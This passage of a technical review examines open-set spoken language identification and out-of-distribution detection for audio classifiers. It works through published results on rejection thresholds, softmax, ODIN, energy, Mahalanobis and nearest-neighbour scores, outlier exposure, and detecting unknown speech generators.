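Eyceoz and colleagues favoured a setting of 0.8, which gave the highest overall accuracy, 83.3%. At that setting, the network detected four out of five clips in unknown languages but misclassified about one in ten of the target-language clips it would otherwise have identified correctly.

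The best threshold depended on the mix of languages in the test, where about 40% of clips were in Javanese or Bengali. If only 5% of clips had been in those languages, overall accuracy would have been 85.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and 90.6% at 0.6, and a network that never rejected a clip would also have scored about 90%.

The team also chose the threshold using the test clips. This probably inflated the result only slightly, because overall accuracy hardly changes for thresholds between 0.79 and 0.81. A bigger concern is that a threshold that suits Javanese and Bengali might not suit other languages.

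Testing two unknown languages is enough to show that the network tends to be less confident about unfamiliar speech, and how much accuracy is lost at a given rejection rate. It is weak evidence of how often the network would reject a third unknown language, however many clips are tested, because languages differ greatly in how easily a system confuses them with its targets. Suppose that true rejection rates were spread evenly between 40% and 100% across the world's languages (an invented range). The average for two randomly chosen languages would typically miss the average across all languages by about 10 percentage points, and the average for 19 languages by about 3. Javanese and Bengali may also have been fairly easy to reject, since neither is as close to a target language as Portuguese is to Spanish.

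The network may also have been reacting partly to unfamiliar recording conditions. The Javanese and Bengali clips came from crowdsourced collections that supplied none of the target languages, while the Russian clips came from audiobooks and the Mandarin clips from smartphones.

*Robust Open-Set Spoken Language Identification and the CU MultiLang Dataset* (Eyceoz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used 32 target languages and 19 out-of-set ones. Some of the out-of-set languages were closely related to targets, as Norwegian is to Swedish. When a smaller TDNN had to choose a target language for each four-second clip, it correctly identified 91.8% of the target-language clips. Its EER for separating known from unknown languages was 19%, at a threshold of 0.65. The 2022 network's EER was at most about 17%, so the earlier result doesn't seem to have depended on using two easy languages, though the networks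 and recordings differed.

The 2023 system can also learn to identify languages that it has rejected:

1. If the highest softmax probability is below the threshold, the system treats the clip as out-of-set.
2. It takes the 256 numbers that the TDNN computes for each slice of sound, two layers before the output, and joins them into one long list.
3. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) reduces the list to the 18 combinations that best separate the out-of-set languages collected so far.
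4. Probabilistic LDA, which models how much recordings vary within a language and between languages, picks the likeliest of those languages.
5. If no language is likely enough, the clip may be in a new one. Developers can then add a labelled class for it and refit steps 3 and 4.

The TDNN stays the same, so adding a language takes much less computation than retraining the network. Steps 3 and 4 identified the right language for 72.9% of clips in the 19 out-of-set languages. However, the team had already fitted these steps to all 19 languages at once, using 80% of the recordings in each, so the experiment doesn't show how well the system would learn a twentieth language from a few clips.

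The 72.9% also leaves out mistakes in step 1, which would keep 19% of these clips from reaching the later steps at the 0.65 threshold. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, only about 59% of clips would get the right label.

In these later steps, the system often confused Albanian with Ukrainian, Finnish with Armenian, and Nepali with Romanian, among others. The languages in each of these pairs are not closely related, but their recordings came from the same source collection. The system may therefore have learned characteristics of the recordings as well as the languages.

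### Comparing a recording with examples

A system can sometimes recognise a language it was never trained on if it has a sample to compare against. The TidyLang Challenge, a 2026 public competition, tested this on 40 languages absent from its training data. In each trial, the system received 20 to 65 seconds of sample speech (enrolment speech) and a separate test utterance, then returned a score for how likely the two were to be in the same language. Another task tested ordinary identification of the 35 training languages.

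The organisers of the TidyLang Challenge drew on Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers reading aloud, and chose people who had recorded in two to ten languages. The *Challenge Description* explains that a network can otherwise recognise voices instead of languages. It would then wrongly match one person's French with the same person's German, and it might fail to match two people who both spoke French. In *Speaker-Aware Language Verification Based on Attentive Pooling, Mixture of Experts*, Penagarikano, Rodriguez-Fuentes and colleagues (2026) estimated whether the two recordings had the same speaker and used the estimate to weight two scoring models, one specialised in pairs from the same speaker and the other in pairs from different speakers.

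Fang and colleagues used a margin loss, a training method that pushes languages farther apart. Their network learns one direction for each training language and scores a recording by the cosine of the angle θ between its embedding and that direction. Ordinary training puts little pressure on the network once the right language is comfortably ahead. The margin loss adds an extra angle m to the right language's angle before computing its probability:

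p = exp(s · cos(θ_right + m)) / [exp(s · cos(θ_right + m)) + Σ exp(s · cos θ_wrong)]

The sum runs over all the wrong languages, and training minimises −log p. Fang and colleagues set m to 0.2 radians, about 11.5 degrees, and the scale s to 30.

Suppose there are only two languages, and a recording's embedding lies 60 degrees from the right one and 65 degrees from the wrong one. Without the margin, the right language has a probability of 91%. With the margin, its angle counts as 71.5 degrees and its probability drops to 4%, so training keeps pulling the embedding towards it. A variant called real additive margin softmax concentrates on wrong languages whose scores are still close to the right one's.

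The table shows accuracy averaged over the 35 training languages, weighting each equally, and the EER for matching speech in the unseen languages.

| System | Accuracy, training languages | EER, unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| Fang and colleagues, XLS-R encoder | 65.7% | not reported |
| Fang and colleagues, ECAPA-TDNN encoder, angular margin | 86.0% | 17.1% |
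| Fang and colleagues, ECAPA-TDNN encoder, real margin | 85.9% | 16.4% |
| Winning system | 96.8% | 3.1% |

The margin loss cannot explain most of the improvement over the baseline, because the baseline used one too. The choice of encoder mattered more. The baseline used wav2vec 2.0, which, like XLS-R, is self-supervised, meaning that it first learned from unlabelled speech. Fang and colleagues' ECAPA-TDNN had already learned to identify the 107 languages in VoxLingua107, a labelled collection of YouTube speech.

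The TidyLang Challenge's *Challenge Task* restricts the data that entrants may train on but lets them start from any public pre-trained model. Some of the 40 "unseen" languages may therefore have been among the 107 that the encoder was already trained on. If so, the EER of 16.4% understates the error rate for languages that are new to the encoder.

*LLM-Based Language Verification and Multimodal Ensemble for Spoken Language Recognition* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes the winning system, which produces several automatic transcriptions of the enrolment speech and the test utterance. A large language model reasons over the transcriptions to judge whether the language is the same, and the final score combines this judgment with acoustic evidence. The EER of 3.1% shows that a system can match speech in an unfamiliar language well when it has a sample of that language.

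Detecting an unknown language differs from verification because the system has no sample of the language to compare against. Every trial in the TidyLang Challenge's *Evaluation Plan* compares two recordings, and no trial requires a system to recognise that an utterance is in a language it doesn't know. Verification could help an archivist with a minute of speech in a rare language find more of it, but it doesn't directly help a call centre that receives a language nobody expected.

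A developer could use a matching system to reject unknown languages by enrolling every supported language and rejecting any recording that matches none of them. If false matches were independent, a recording in an unknown language would match at least one of 35 supported languages 67% of the time at a false match rate of 3.1% per language, and almost always at 16.4%. False matches probably cluster among related languages, so the true figures would be lower. The developer could also raise the threshold, but the system would then wrongly reject more recordings in supported languages. Even so, an EER for matching pairs can make a system look much better at rejecting unknown languages than it is.

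### Training on thousands of languages

Eyceoz and colleagues remarked in 2022 that developers usually get around the limits of closed-set identification by including hundreds of languages. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) describes Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) project, which trained language identifiers for 126, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,017 languages. Each combines a self-supervised encoder of about one billion parameters with a final layer that has one output per language, so even the largest is closed-set.

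The researchers began with 126 languages and added more, starting with the most widely spoken. They then measured accuracy on four collections, two of which (FLEURS and VoxLingua107) had also supplied training data.

| Test collection | 126-language identifier | 256-language identifier | 1,024-language identifier | 4,017-language identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS (102 languages) | 97.5% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
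| VoxLingua107 (33 languages) | 93.9% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| BABEL (23 languages) | 84.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| VoxPopuli (25 languages) | 87.3% | 87.6% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

Adding almost 3,900 languages only slightly reduced accuracy on the original ones. The largest drop was on BABEL, a set of telephone conversations in African and Asian languages, and all of it came with the first 130 added languages.

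These tests don't measure how well the identifier recognises the added languages, because the test collections cover at most 102 languages. The results may also understate the confusion between old and new languages. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Omnilingual ASR* that much of the MMS speech is religious. A network might distinguish a Wikipedia sentence in a major language from a rare language partly because it was trained only on religious recordings of the rare one. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) examines another weakness of the MMS identifiers, their errors on accented English.

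Even an accurate identifier can be wrong most of the times it reports a rare language. Suppose an archive holds a million clips in major languages and 50 in a rare one. An identifier with 97.2% accuracy mislabels about 28,000 of the major-language clips. If one in a hundred of those mistakes goes to the rare language, its label will be wrong about 280 times and right at most 50 times. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018) describes a similar, earlier problem with text, in which an identifier from a family that came to support 1,311 languages lost accuracy on new kinds of text because it detected many languages that weren't there.

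A longer list also contains more closely related languages. *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Alumäe and Fedorchenko, 2025) reports the errors of a system that won a competition covering 154 languages, with an identification accuracy of 86.8%. The system often labelled Tamil as Telugu, Urdu as Hindi, Tswana as Southern Sotho and Northern Frisian as Dutch. On speech in regional dialects and accents, it labelled some German as Luxembourgish, a mistake it could make only because Luxembourgish was on the list.

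It sometimes confused unrelated languages, mistaking Greek for Highland Puebla Nahuatl, a language of Mexico, and Arabic for Northeastern Thai. Alumäe and Fedorchenko suspect that the system had learned Nahuatl and Northeastern Thai badly, perhaps from poor training data. A system can therefore mistake almost any language for one it has learned badly, and a list of thousands of languages is likely to include many with little good training data.

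Their system also lets a team add a language for which it has text but no recordings. One of its two parts transcribes any speech into Latin letters. A small statistical model for each candidate language, built only from text, then scores how well those letters fit. This part alone was right 70.7% of the time on development data, compared with 85.3% for a classifier based on audio embeddings. Averaging the two sets of scores raised accuracy to 89.9%. The transcriber had already been trained on labelled speech in 1,078 languages, so the 70.7% does not measure performance on languages with no audio at all.

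### Transcribing languages outside the list

Meta's Omnilingual ASR is a family of speech recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. Keren and colleagues tested the recognisers on 32 languages withheld from training. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters as a percentage of the characters in the correct text.

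Without any examples of the new language, one design had an error rate of 26.3% and another 31.0%. A version given ten transcribed recordings just before the new utterance had an error rate of 14.4%. In another experiment, on newly collected and often noisy speech, a model never trained on the new languages had an error rate of 47.0% on them, compared with 22.6% for a model that had been.

The recogniser transcribed the missing languages instead of rejecting them. When German was withheld, it transcribed the question "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas komt als nekstes". A German speaker could work out the meaning, but someone who didn't know the language might not realise that anything was wrong. The version that takes examples came closer to the correct spelling, but someone must first notice that the language is unsupported and then supply the examples.

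Being on the list doesn't guarantee good results either. Even the largest model had a character error rate below 10% on only 195 of 546 supported languages with less than ten hours of training speech. Keren and colleagues also found that the recogniser sometimes writes in the wrong language when two languages are closely related. They therefore let users specify the language with a code, which cut the average error rate on Common Voice from 11.8% to 7.9%. The code for "unknown language" only means that the user hasn't specified one, and the recogniser cannot return it as an answer.

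### Does wide coverage make rejection unnecessary?

The best argument for relying on supporting more languages is that each added language leaves fewer unknown recordings to catch, while a rejection rule keeps discarding recordings in supported languages. If 1% of a service's recordings are in unsupported languages and its detector has the 19% error rate of Eyceoz and colleagues' 2023 system, it would correctly reject 81 out of 10,000 recordings and wrongly reject 1,881. Most developers would do better to add languages or improve the detector than to use one with that error rate.

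Coverage will still be incomplete. People speak more than 7,000 languages, so even the 4,017-language identifier leaves out about 3,000, and Keren and colleagues accept that no model can include every language in advance. For speakers of the missing languages, the error rate is 100%, however small their share of the recordings. A longer list of languages also doesn't help with coughing, rain or silence. In the talk *Improving Spoken Language Identification for Non-Native Speech (Not Only)*, Alumäe (2026) said that identification is still useful in front of a highly multilingual system because it can show whether the system supports the user's language.

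This suggests that a service supporting 35 languages could run an identifier that covers 4,017 and reject any recording whose label is not one of the 35. The identifier would cover most of the languages that the service does not support. If a recording were in one of the 3,000 languages missing from both, the identifier would probably choose a related language, which in many cases would also be outside the 35. The method would fail mainly where the nearest relative was a supported language. It needs no confidence threshold, and it is a larger version of what the Brno–Agnitio team did in 2009 with 34 extra languages.

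The published MMS accuracies don't measure how well this would work on languages missing from the identifier, and tests of rejection with self-supervised embeddings appear to be rare. The TidyLang results are related, but they concern matching rather than rejection. Wang, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Geolocation-Aware Robust Spoken Language Identification*, fine-tuned the MMS encoder to identify languages and predict where each is spoken. A version trained on 157 languages reached 97.7% accuracy on FLEURS. They also trained versions on VoxLingua107 alone and tested them on FLEURS and other collections, but left out languages that VoxLingua107 lacks. Testing on the roughly 19 such languages in FLEURS would have shown whether the system could detect unfamiliar languages.

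## How do general out-of-distribution detectors score an audio input?

Researchers developed most general OOD detectors on photographs, but the detectors need only a trained classifier, so they can also be attached to a language identifier or a keyword spotter. Some compute a detection score from the classifier's logits, others from its embedding. Most of these scores need no examples from outside the classifier's training data, unlike the extra class in the Brno–Agnitio language identifier.

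### Scores computed from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the highest softmax probability, which Eyceoz and colleagues later used to reject Javanese and Bengali:

S(x) = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A classifier usually favours one class more clearly when the input is familiar, so its highest class probability can serve as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The probability itself can be badly misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its highest probability averaged 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits tended to score even higher. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the score as a general baseline that is still hard to beat.

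Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested the softmax score on speech. They trained a network to recognise English phones (individual speech sounds), then tested it on recordings with added noise from places such as airports, trains and restaurants, and on Chinese speech. The AUROC was between 98% and 100% for each kind of noise but only 85% for Chinese speech. The network outputs a "blank" symbol for most slices of sound, with high confidence whatever the input, so Hendrycks and Gimpel had to leave the blank out of the softmax before the score was of much use.

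The noise more than doubled that network's errors. A second network's error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and its AUROC for the same kinds of noise was between 68% and 94%. The softmax score's main weakness is that it measures the classifier's uncertainty, and an unfamiliar input doesn't always make the classifier uncertain.

ODIN, by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, modifies the softmax score by dividing every logit by a temperature T, often 1,000:

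S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose one clip has logits of 5, 3 and −5, and another has 5, 2.3 and 2.3. Both have a highest softmax probability of 88%, but the top logit exceeds the others by an average of 6 in the first clip and 2.7 in the second. At a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on this average difference, so ODIN ranks the first clip as more familiar (33.47% against 33.39% when T is 1,000). Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have logits like those of the first clip. For example, a photograph of a dog gets a fairly high logit for "cat" but very low ones for "car" and "truck". Similarly, a Spanish recording might get a fairly high logit for Portuguese and a very low one for Mandarin.

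ODIN also nudges the input before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

ODIN shifts each input value, such as one cell of a spectrogram, by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score. The score usually rises more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. In one image test, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. It is slower than the plain softmax score because it computes a gradient for every input and runs the network a second time.

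ODIN's main weakness is that someone has to choose T and ε. Liang and colleagues chose them using 1,000 images from each OOD data set they then tested the detector on. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that the procedure yields a separate ε for each kind of unfamiliar input. No one can know in advance which kind a deployed system will receive. *Generalized ODIN* replaces the procedure with a search that needs only in-distribution data.

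Tuning didn't help much with near-OOD images either. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in an image collection and used the other 20 as unknown classes. ODIN reduced the network's FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1% on the unknown classes, compared with a drop from 72.9% to 22.7% on crops from a different collection.

Neither softmax nor ODIN's temperature can use the overall level of the logits. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (2, −6, −7) have the same gaps, so both give a highest softmax probability of 99.95%. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level, called the energy:

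E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Lower energy means a more familiar input. The two sets of logits have energies of −10.0005 and −2.0005, which are exactly 8 apart. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They show that the softmax score misses the difference because its logarithm equals the energy plus the largest logit. When an input is familiar, its energy tends to be low and its largest logit tends to be high, so the two partly cancel when added.

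With a classifier of small photographs, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 over six data sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC improved much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six.

The weakness of energy is that it depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training doesn't fix because it has no effect on the softmax probabilities or the training loss. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, and in their experiments it mostly did, but the loss function doesn't guarantee it. Energy is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. A clip with logits of (10, 9.9, 9.9) has an energy of −11.03, so it would rank as more familiar than the clip with logits of (10, 2, 1), even though the identifier can hardly assign it to any one language.

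### Distances between embeddings

The logits contain only what the last layer needs to separate the known classes. The embedding just before them is much longer and may still carry signs that an input is strange. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted the same kind of model as the Brno–Agnitio backend to embeddings, with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The detection score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance from the embedding h to the nearest class centre μₖ:

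M(x) = −minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distance relative to normal variation. Suppose an embedding has two independent numbers, and within a language the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. A clip that differs from the centre by 10 in the first number has a squared distance of 1, which is typical, while a clip that differs by only 5 in the second has a squared distance of 25.

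Lee and colleagues tested a classifier of everyday objects on photographs of house numbers. FPR95 was 67.5% with softmax and 45.5% with the Mahalanobis distance alone. It fell to 3.6% when they added an ODIN-style nudge and combined distances from several layers of the network. Most of the improvement came from these additions, which need their own tuning.

The distance assumes that the embeddings of each class are roughly Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the embeddings of an image classifier and found that no class had a Gaussian distribution. With thousands of images per class, such a test can detect departures too small to matter, but the detector's results were also very uneven, with an FPR95 of 9.2% on house numbers and 83.5% on photographs of places. Σ is also hard to estimate. For embeddings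 of 1,024 numbers, it has 524,800 separate entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer training clips than numbers in the embedding.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced failures on near-OOD inputs to parts of the embedding that don't help separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In one test with images, unfamiliar inputs differed from familiar ones only in the 120 directions in which the embeddings varied most. The remaining directions showed no difference but still added to the distance.

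Suppose an embedding has 1,000 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unknown language shifts only one of them, by 5 from its usual value. That shift adds about 25 to the squared distance. The other 999 numbers add about 999, give or take 45, for any clip, so the useful signal is smaller than the random variation.

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, with centre μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

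RMDₖ(x) = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ) − (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀)

The score is the negative of the smallest RMDₖ. In a direction where all the classes have the same centre and spread, the two terms cancel, so the 999 useless numbers don't affect the score. Ren and colleagues simulated such a case, and this score raised the AUROC from 83% to 100%. Apart from a constant, the score is a log-likelihood ratio between the best class and the background. The wide Gaussian in the Brno–Agnitio system served the same purpose as this background but used data from extra languages, while Ren and colleagues use only the classifier's own training data.

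On real data, with networks trained from scratch, the relative distance had an AUROC 1 to 16 percentage points higher than the plain distance. Its AUROC was at most 2.5 points higher than that of the softmax score. With large pre-trained networks fine-tuned for the task, the plain distance did slightly better in three of six comparisons, possibly because fine-tuning had already removed most of the unhelpful variation.

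The relative distance could miss a sound that the plain distance would detect. A cough or a burst of static, for example, might be unusual only in directions where the known languages don't differ from one another, and the subtraction cancels exactly those directions.

Sun and colleagues avoid Gaussians altogether. They divide each embedding by its length, so that only its direction counts, and store the result for every training example. The score of a new input is the negative of its distance to the k-th nearest stored embedding:

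S(x) = −‖h/‖h‖ − h₍ₖ₎/‖h₍ₖ₎‖‖

Here h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest training embedding after this scaling. If the angle between it and the new input's embedding is 30 degrees, the distance is 0.52, and at 90 degrees it is 1.41. Using, for example, the 50th nearest neighbour instead of the nearest prevents one odd or mislabelled training clip from making an unfamiliar input look familiar.

On the same image classifier, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29.2% and the Mahalanobis distance 37.9%. The Mahalanobis distance did better on images of house numbers, accepting 9.2% of them, compared with 28.0% for nearest neighbours. Training the network to pull images of the same class closer together reduced the nearest-neighbour average to 11.1%.

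That improvement also suggests a weakness, since the method can be no better than its embedding. If training didn't separate Javanese from Indonesian, the embedding of a Javanese clip may lie among those of Indonesian clips. Storage is a smaller concern. A million embeddings of 1,024 numbers each take up about 4 gigabytes, and existing software can search them quickly.

### Turning a recording into one embedding

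Recordings can last anywhere from a second to an hour, so many audio networks compute an embedding for each short stretch of sound and then pool the embeddings, usually by averaging them. A detector that works on the pooled embedding can't use any information lost in the pooling.

Averaging a recording's embeddings can hide a short unfamiliar segment. If one second of a ten-second recording is in an unknown language and its embeddings lie 10 units away from the rest, the average moves by only 1 unit. Averaging can also hide a recording that is unfamiliar throughout. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with sequences of two embeddings. Each familiar sequence has one embedding near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar sequence has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every average is close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the familiar sequences from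 the unfamiliar ones.

Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the embeddings:

z̄ = Σₛ aₛzₛ, where aₛ = exp(β zₛ·w) / Σₜ exp(β zₜ·w)

The vector w is learned, and β controls how much extra weight the average gives to embeddings that point in the same direction as w. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the embedding (1, 1) in a familiar sequence gets 98% of the weight, and the pooled result is about (0.96, 0.96). In an unfamiliar sequence, both embeddings get equal weight and the result is still (0, 0), so the two kinds of sequence are now easy to tell apart.

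AP-OOD learns many such vectors, pools the recording once with each, and adds up the squared differences from the same calculation on the training data:

d²(x) = Σⱼ (wⱼ·z̄ⱼ − wⱼ·μⱼ)²

Pooling all the training embeddings with wⱼ gives μⱼ. When β is zero, every embedding gets the same weight, and with enough vectors the formula becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to a single centre.

Hofmann and colleagues designed AP-OOD for text, and their only audio test used recordings of machines. They trained a network to identify 7 kinds of machine from recordings of 10 to 12 seconds, then tested it with the sounds of 8 other kinds. AP-OOD's FPR95 was 22.4%, compared with 36.4% for the softmax score. Machine noise is much steadier than speech, so the test gives little idea of how AP-OOD would handle a brief switch into an unknown language. On text, the benefit varied widely. For a system that summarises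 news articles, average FPR95 fell from 27.8% with the best older method to 4.7%, but for a translation system it fell only from 80.3% to 75.3%.

### Training a model to notice unfamiliar input

All of these scores except AP-OOD can be computed from a finished classifier, and even AP-OOD leaves the classifier unchanged. Developers can instead change how the classifier learns. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, the classifier trains on an extra collection of unfamiliar examples and learns to give every class the same probability for them:

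loss = −log p_y (familiar examples) + λ · [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ] (outliers)

Here p_y is the probability of the right class, K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight given to the outliers. For the three-language identifier that gave a Javanese clip probabilities of 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%, the term in square brackets is 1.74. Its minimum is 1.10, when each language gets a probability of one third. Once training has flattened the probabilities for outliers, the ordinary softmax score should detect similar inputs.

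Liu and colleagues proposed a version of outlier exposure that raises the energy of outliers above one limit and lowers the energy of familiar examples below another. They fine-tuned an image classifier with each method, using a huge collection of web images as outliers. Compared with using no outliers, average FPR95 fell from 51.0% to 8.5% with outlier exposure and from 33.0% to 3.3% with the energy version. Both gains were far larger than any from changing the score on the same task.

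The gains depend on how well the outliers represent the inputs the system will receive. In *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) note that suitable outliers are scarce in specialised fields and that large outlier collections often contain familiar examples by mistake. Much earlier, Zhang and Hansen's language identification system wrongly accepted far more speech in languages missing from its out-of-set training data. Hofmann and colleagues add that a large, varied outlier set may not exist for a less widely spoken language.

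Wu and colleagues make substitutes by transforming the familiar images, for instance by rotating them. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried something similar with speech in 2016, adding a module to their phone classifier and training it to distinguish clean English from English mixed with artificial noise. Average AUROC on real noises and Chinese speech rose from 80% with softmax to 97% with the module. For Chinese alone, it rose from 79% to 90%, even though the module was not trained on any Chinese.

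Evidential learning needs no outliers. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *FADEL*, applied it to detectors of fake speech, which must cope with synthesis methods that appeared after their training. Their network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each class, which is never negative, and computes a probability and an uncertainty from it:

αₖ = eₖ + 1

pₖ = αₖ / Σⱼ αⱼ

u = K / Σⱼ αⱼ

If the two classes are "genuine" and "fake" and there is no evidence for either, each has a probability of 50% and the uncertainty is 1. Evidence of 8 for "fake" and 0 for "genuine" gives "fake" a probability of 90%, with an uncertainty of 0.2. Evidence of 49 for each gives both a probability of 50%, with an uncertainty of 0.02. The network can therefore distinguish a clip that supports both answers from one that supports neither, whereas softmax would give 50% in both cases.

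Kang and colleagues trained their detectors on 6 ways of producing fake speech and tested them on 13 others. The equal error rate (EER) for telling fake speech from genuine speech fell from 1.47% to 1.21% with the better of two networks. On a newer collection, it fell from 8.08% to 5.60%. Both results are averages of three training runs.

These results show better classification of unfamiliar fakes, but they don't show that the detector can identify them as unfamiliar. "Fake" is still the right answer for a new synthesis method, so the new methods are new conditions, not new classes. Kang and colleagues also compared the average uncertainty for each of the 13 methods with the EER, and found that the two rose together for 10 of them. For the other three, uncertainty was a poor guide to how often the detector was wrong. The training loss doesn't directly require low evidence for unfamiliar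 sound, so it's not surprising that the link sometimes fails.

Prototype networks base their answers on comparisons with pieces of real training recordings. Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026), in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, trained one to identify which speech generator had produced a recording. The network computes an embedding for each region of a four-second spectrogram and compares it with several stored prototypes for each generator. The similarity to a prototype at squared distance d is

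s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

With ε set to 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a squared distance of 10 scores 0.1. The network keeps the best match anywhere in the spectrogram, so a short telltale sound isn't averaged away. However, one familiar region can also make an otherwise strange recording look familiar.

Negroni and colleagues rejected recordings from unknown generators using the difference between a recording's highest and second-highest similarity to known generators. This difference worked much better than the highest similarity alone, because recordings from unknown generators tended to match several known ones weakly.

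The network was trained on 44 families of generators and tested on 11 newer ones. The average AUROC was 89.8% and the average FPR95 was 29.6%, but FPR95 ranged from 4.7% for the generator MiniCPM-o-2.6 to 97.3% for Veena. The network attributed 99.7% of Veena's recordings to a single known generator, Orpheus. Both are built on the same language model, Llama 3B, so Veena sounded almost exactly like Orpheus. Scoring inputs by the margin between the two best matches can't catch this kind of error, because the recordings match one known generator well and no others.

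Storing six prototypes per family instead of three raised accuracy on known generators from 99.3% to 99.7% but lowered the AUROC for unknown ones from 89.8% to 83.8%. A developer who chose between the two designs by accuracy on known generators would therefore have picked the one that was worse at detecting unknown generators. The extra prototypes probably gave audio from unknown generators more chances to match one by accident.

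### An early benchmark for audio

Bukhsh and Saeed (2022) compared several scores on the same audio, including softmax, ODIN, nearest neighbours and GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients. They did not report results for energy or either Mahalanobis distance. The table gives FPR95 for the keyword spotter trained on 31 English words, which identified 90% of its test words correctly.

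| Unfamiliar audio | Softmax | ODIN | GradNorm | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coughs, sneezes and similar sounds (VocalSound) | 36.2% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| Multilingual speech (VoxForge) | 31.2% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 2.7% |
| Emotional speech (CREMA-D) | 31.2% | 2.5% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 34.0% | 5.5% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Spoken requests (Fluent Speech) | 42.8% | 7.3% | 21.9% | 7.6% |
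| Spanish keywords | 67.3% | 56.2% | 56.4% | 39.4% |
| English commands (Speech Commands) | 73.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% | 52.3% |
| Average | 45.1% | 20.0% | 26.8% | 17.0% |

Bukhsh and Saeed emphasise the averages, in which nearest neighbours come first. On five of the seven data sets, however, ODIN was slightly better, with an average FPR95 of 4.1%, compared with 5.5% for nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours came first overall because of the other two data sets, Spanish keywords and English commands, on which they averaged 45.8% and ODIN 59.8%. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on how many near-OOD data sets a benchmark includes.

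Nearest neighbours accepted less than 10% of the audio in five of the seven cases and at least 39% in the other two, so the average of 17.0% also describes none of them well. A spoken word that the keyword spotter doesn't know sounds much more like the audio in the two difficult sets than like rain or a long sentence, so the near-OOD figures are probably the better guide to the spotter's performance in use.

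The English commands may not be a fair test. They are short, common English words, like the spotter's own keywords, and Bukhsh and Saeed do not report whether the two lists overlap. Any clip of a word the spotter had learned would be in-distribution by meaning, so accepting it would be correct. This problem is less likely to affect the Spanish result.

Bukhsh and Saeed repeated the test with a network trained to classify six kinds of human vocal sound, such as coughing and sneezing.

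| Unfamiliar audio | Softmax | ODIN | GradNorm | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English keywords | 82.4% | 87.8% | 83.7% | 53.7% |
| Multilingual speech (VoxForge) | 39.8% | 31.5% | 31.5% | 39.4% |
| Emotional speech (CREMA-D) | 51.7% | 46.9% | 46.3% | 28.3% |
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 49.0% |
| Spoken requests (Fluent Speech) | 57.6% | 55.9% | 52.4% | 42.1% |
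| Spanish keywords | 81.6% | 88.2% | 83.6% | 46.2% |
| English commands (Speech Commands) | 79.6% | 83.7% | 80.5% | 49.0% |
| Average | 64.4% | 64.0% | 61.8% | 43.9% |

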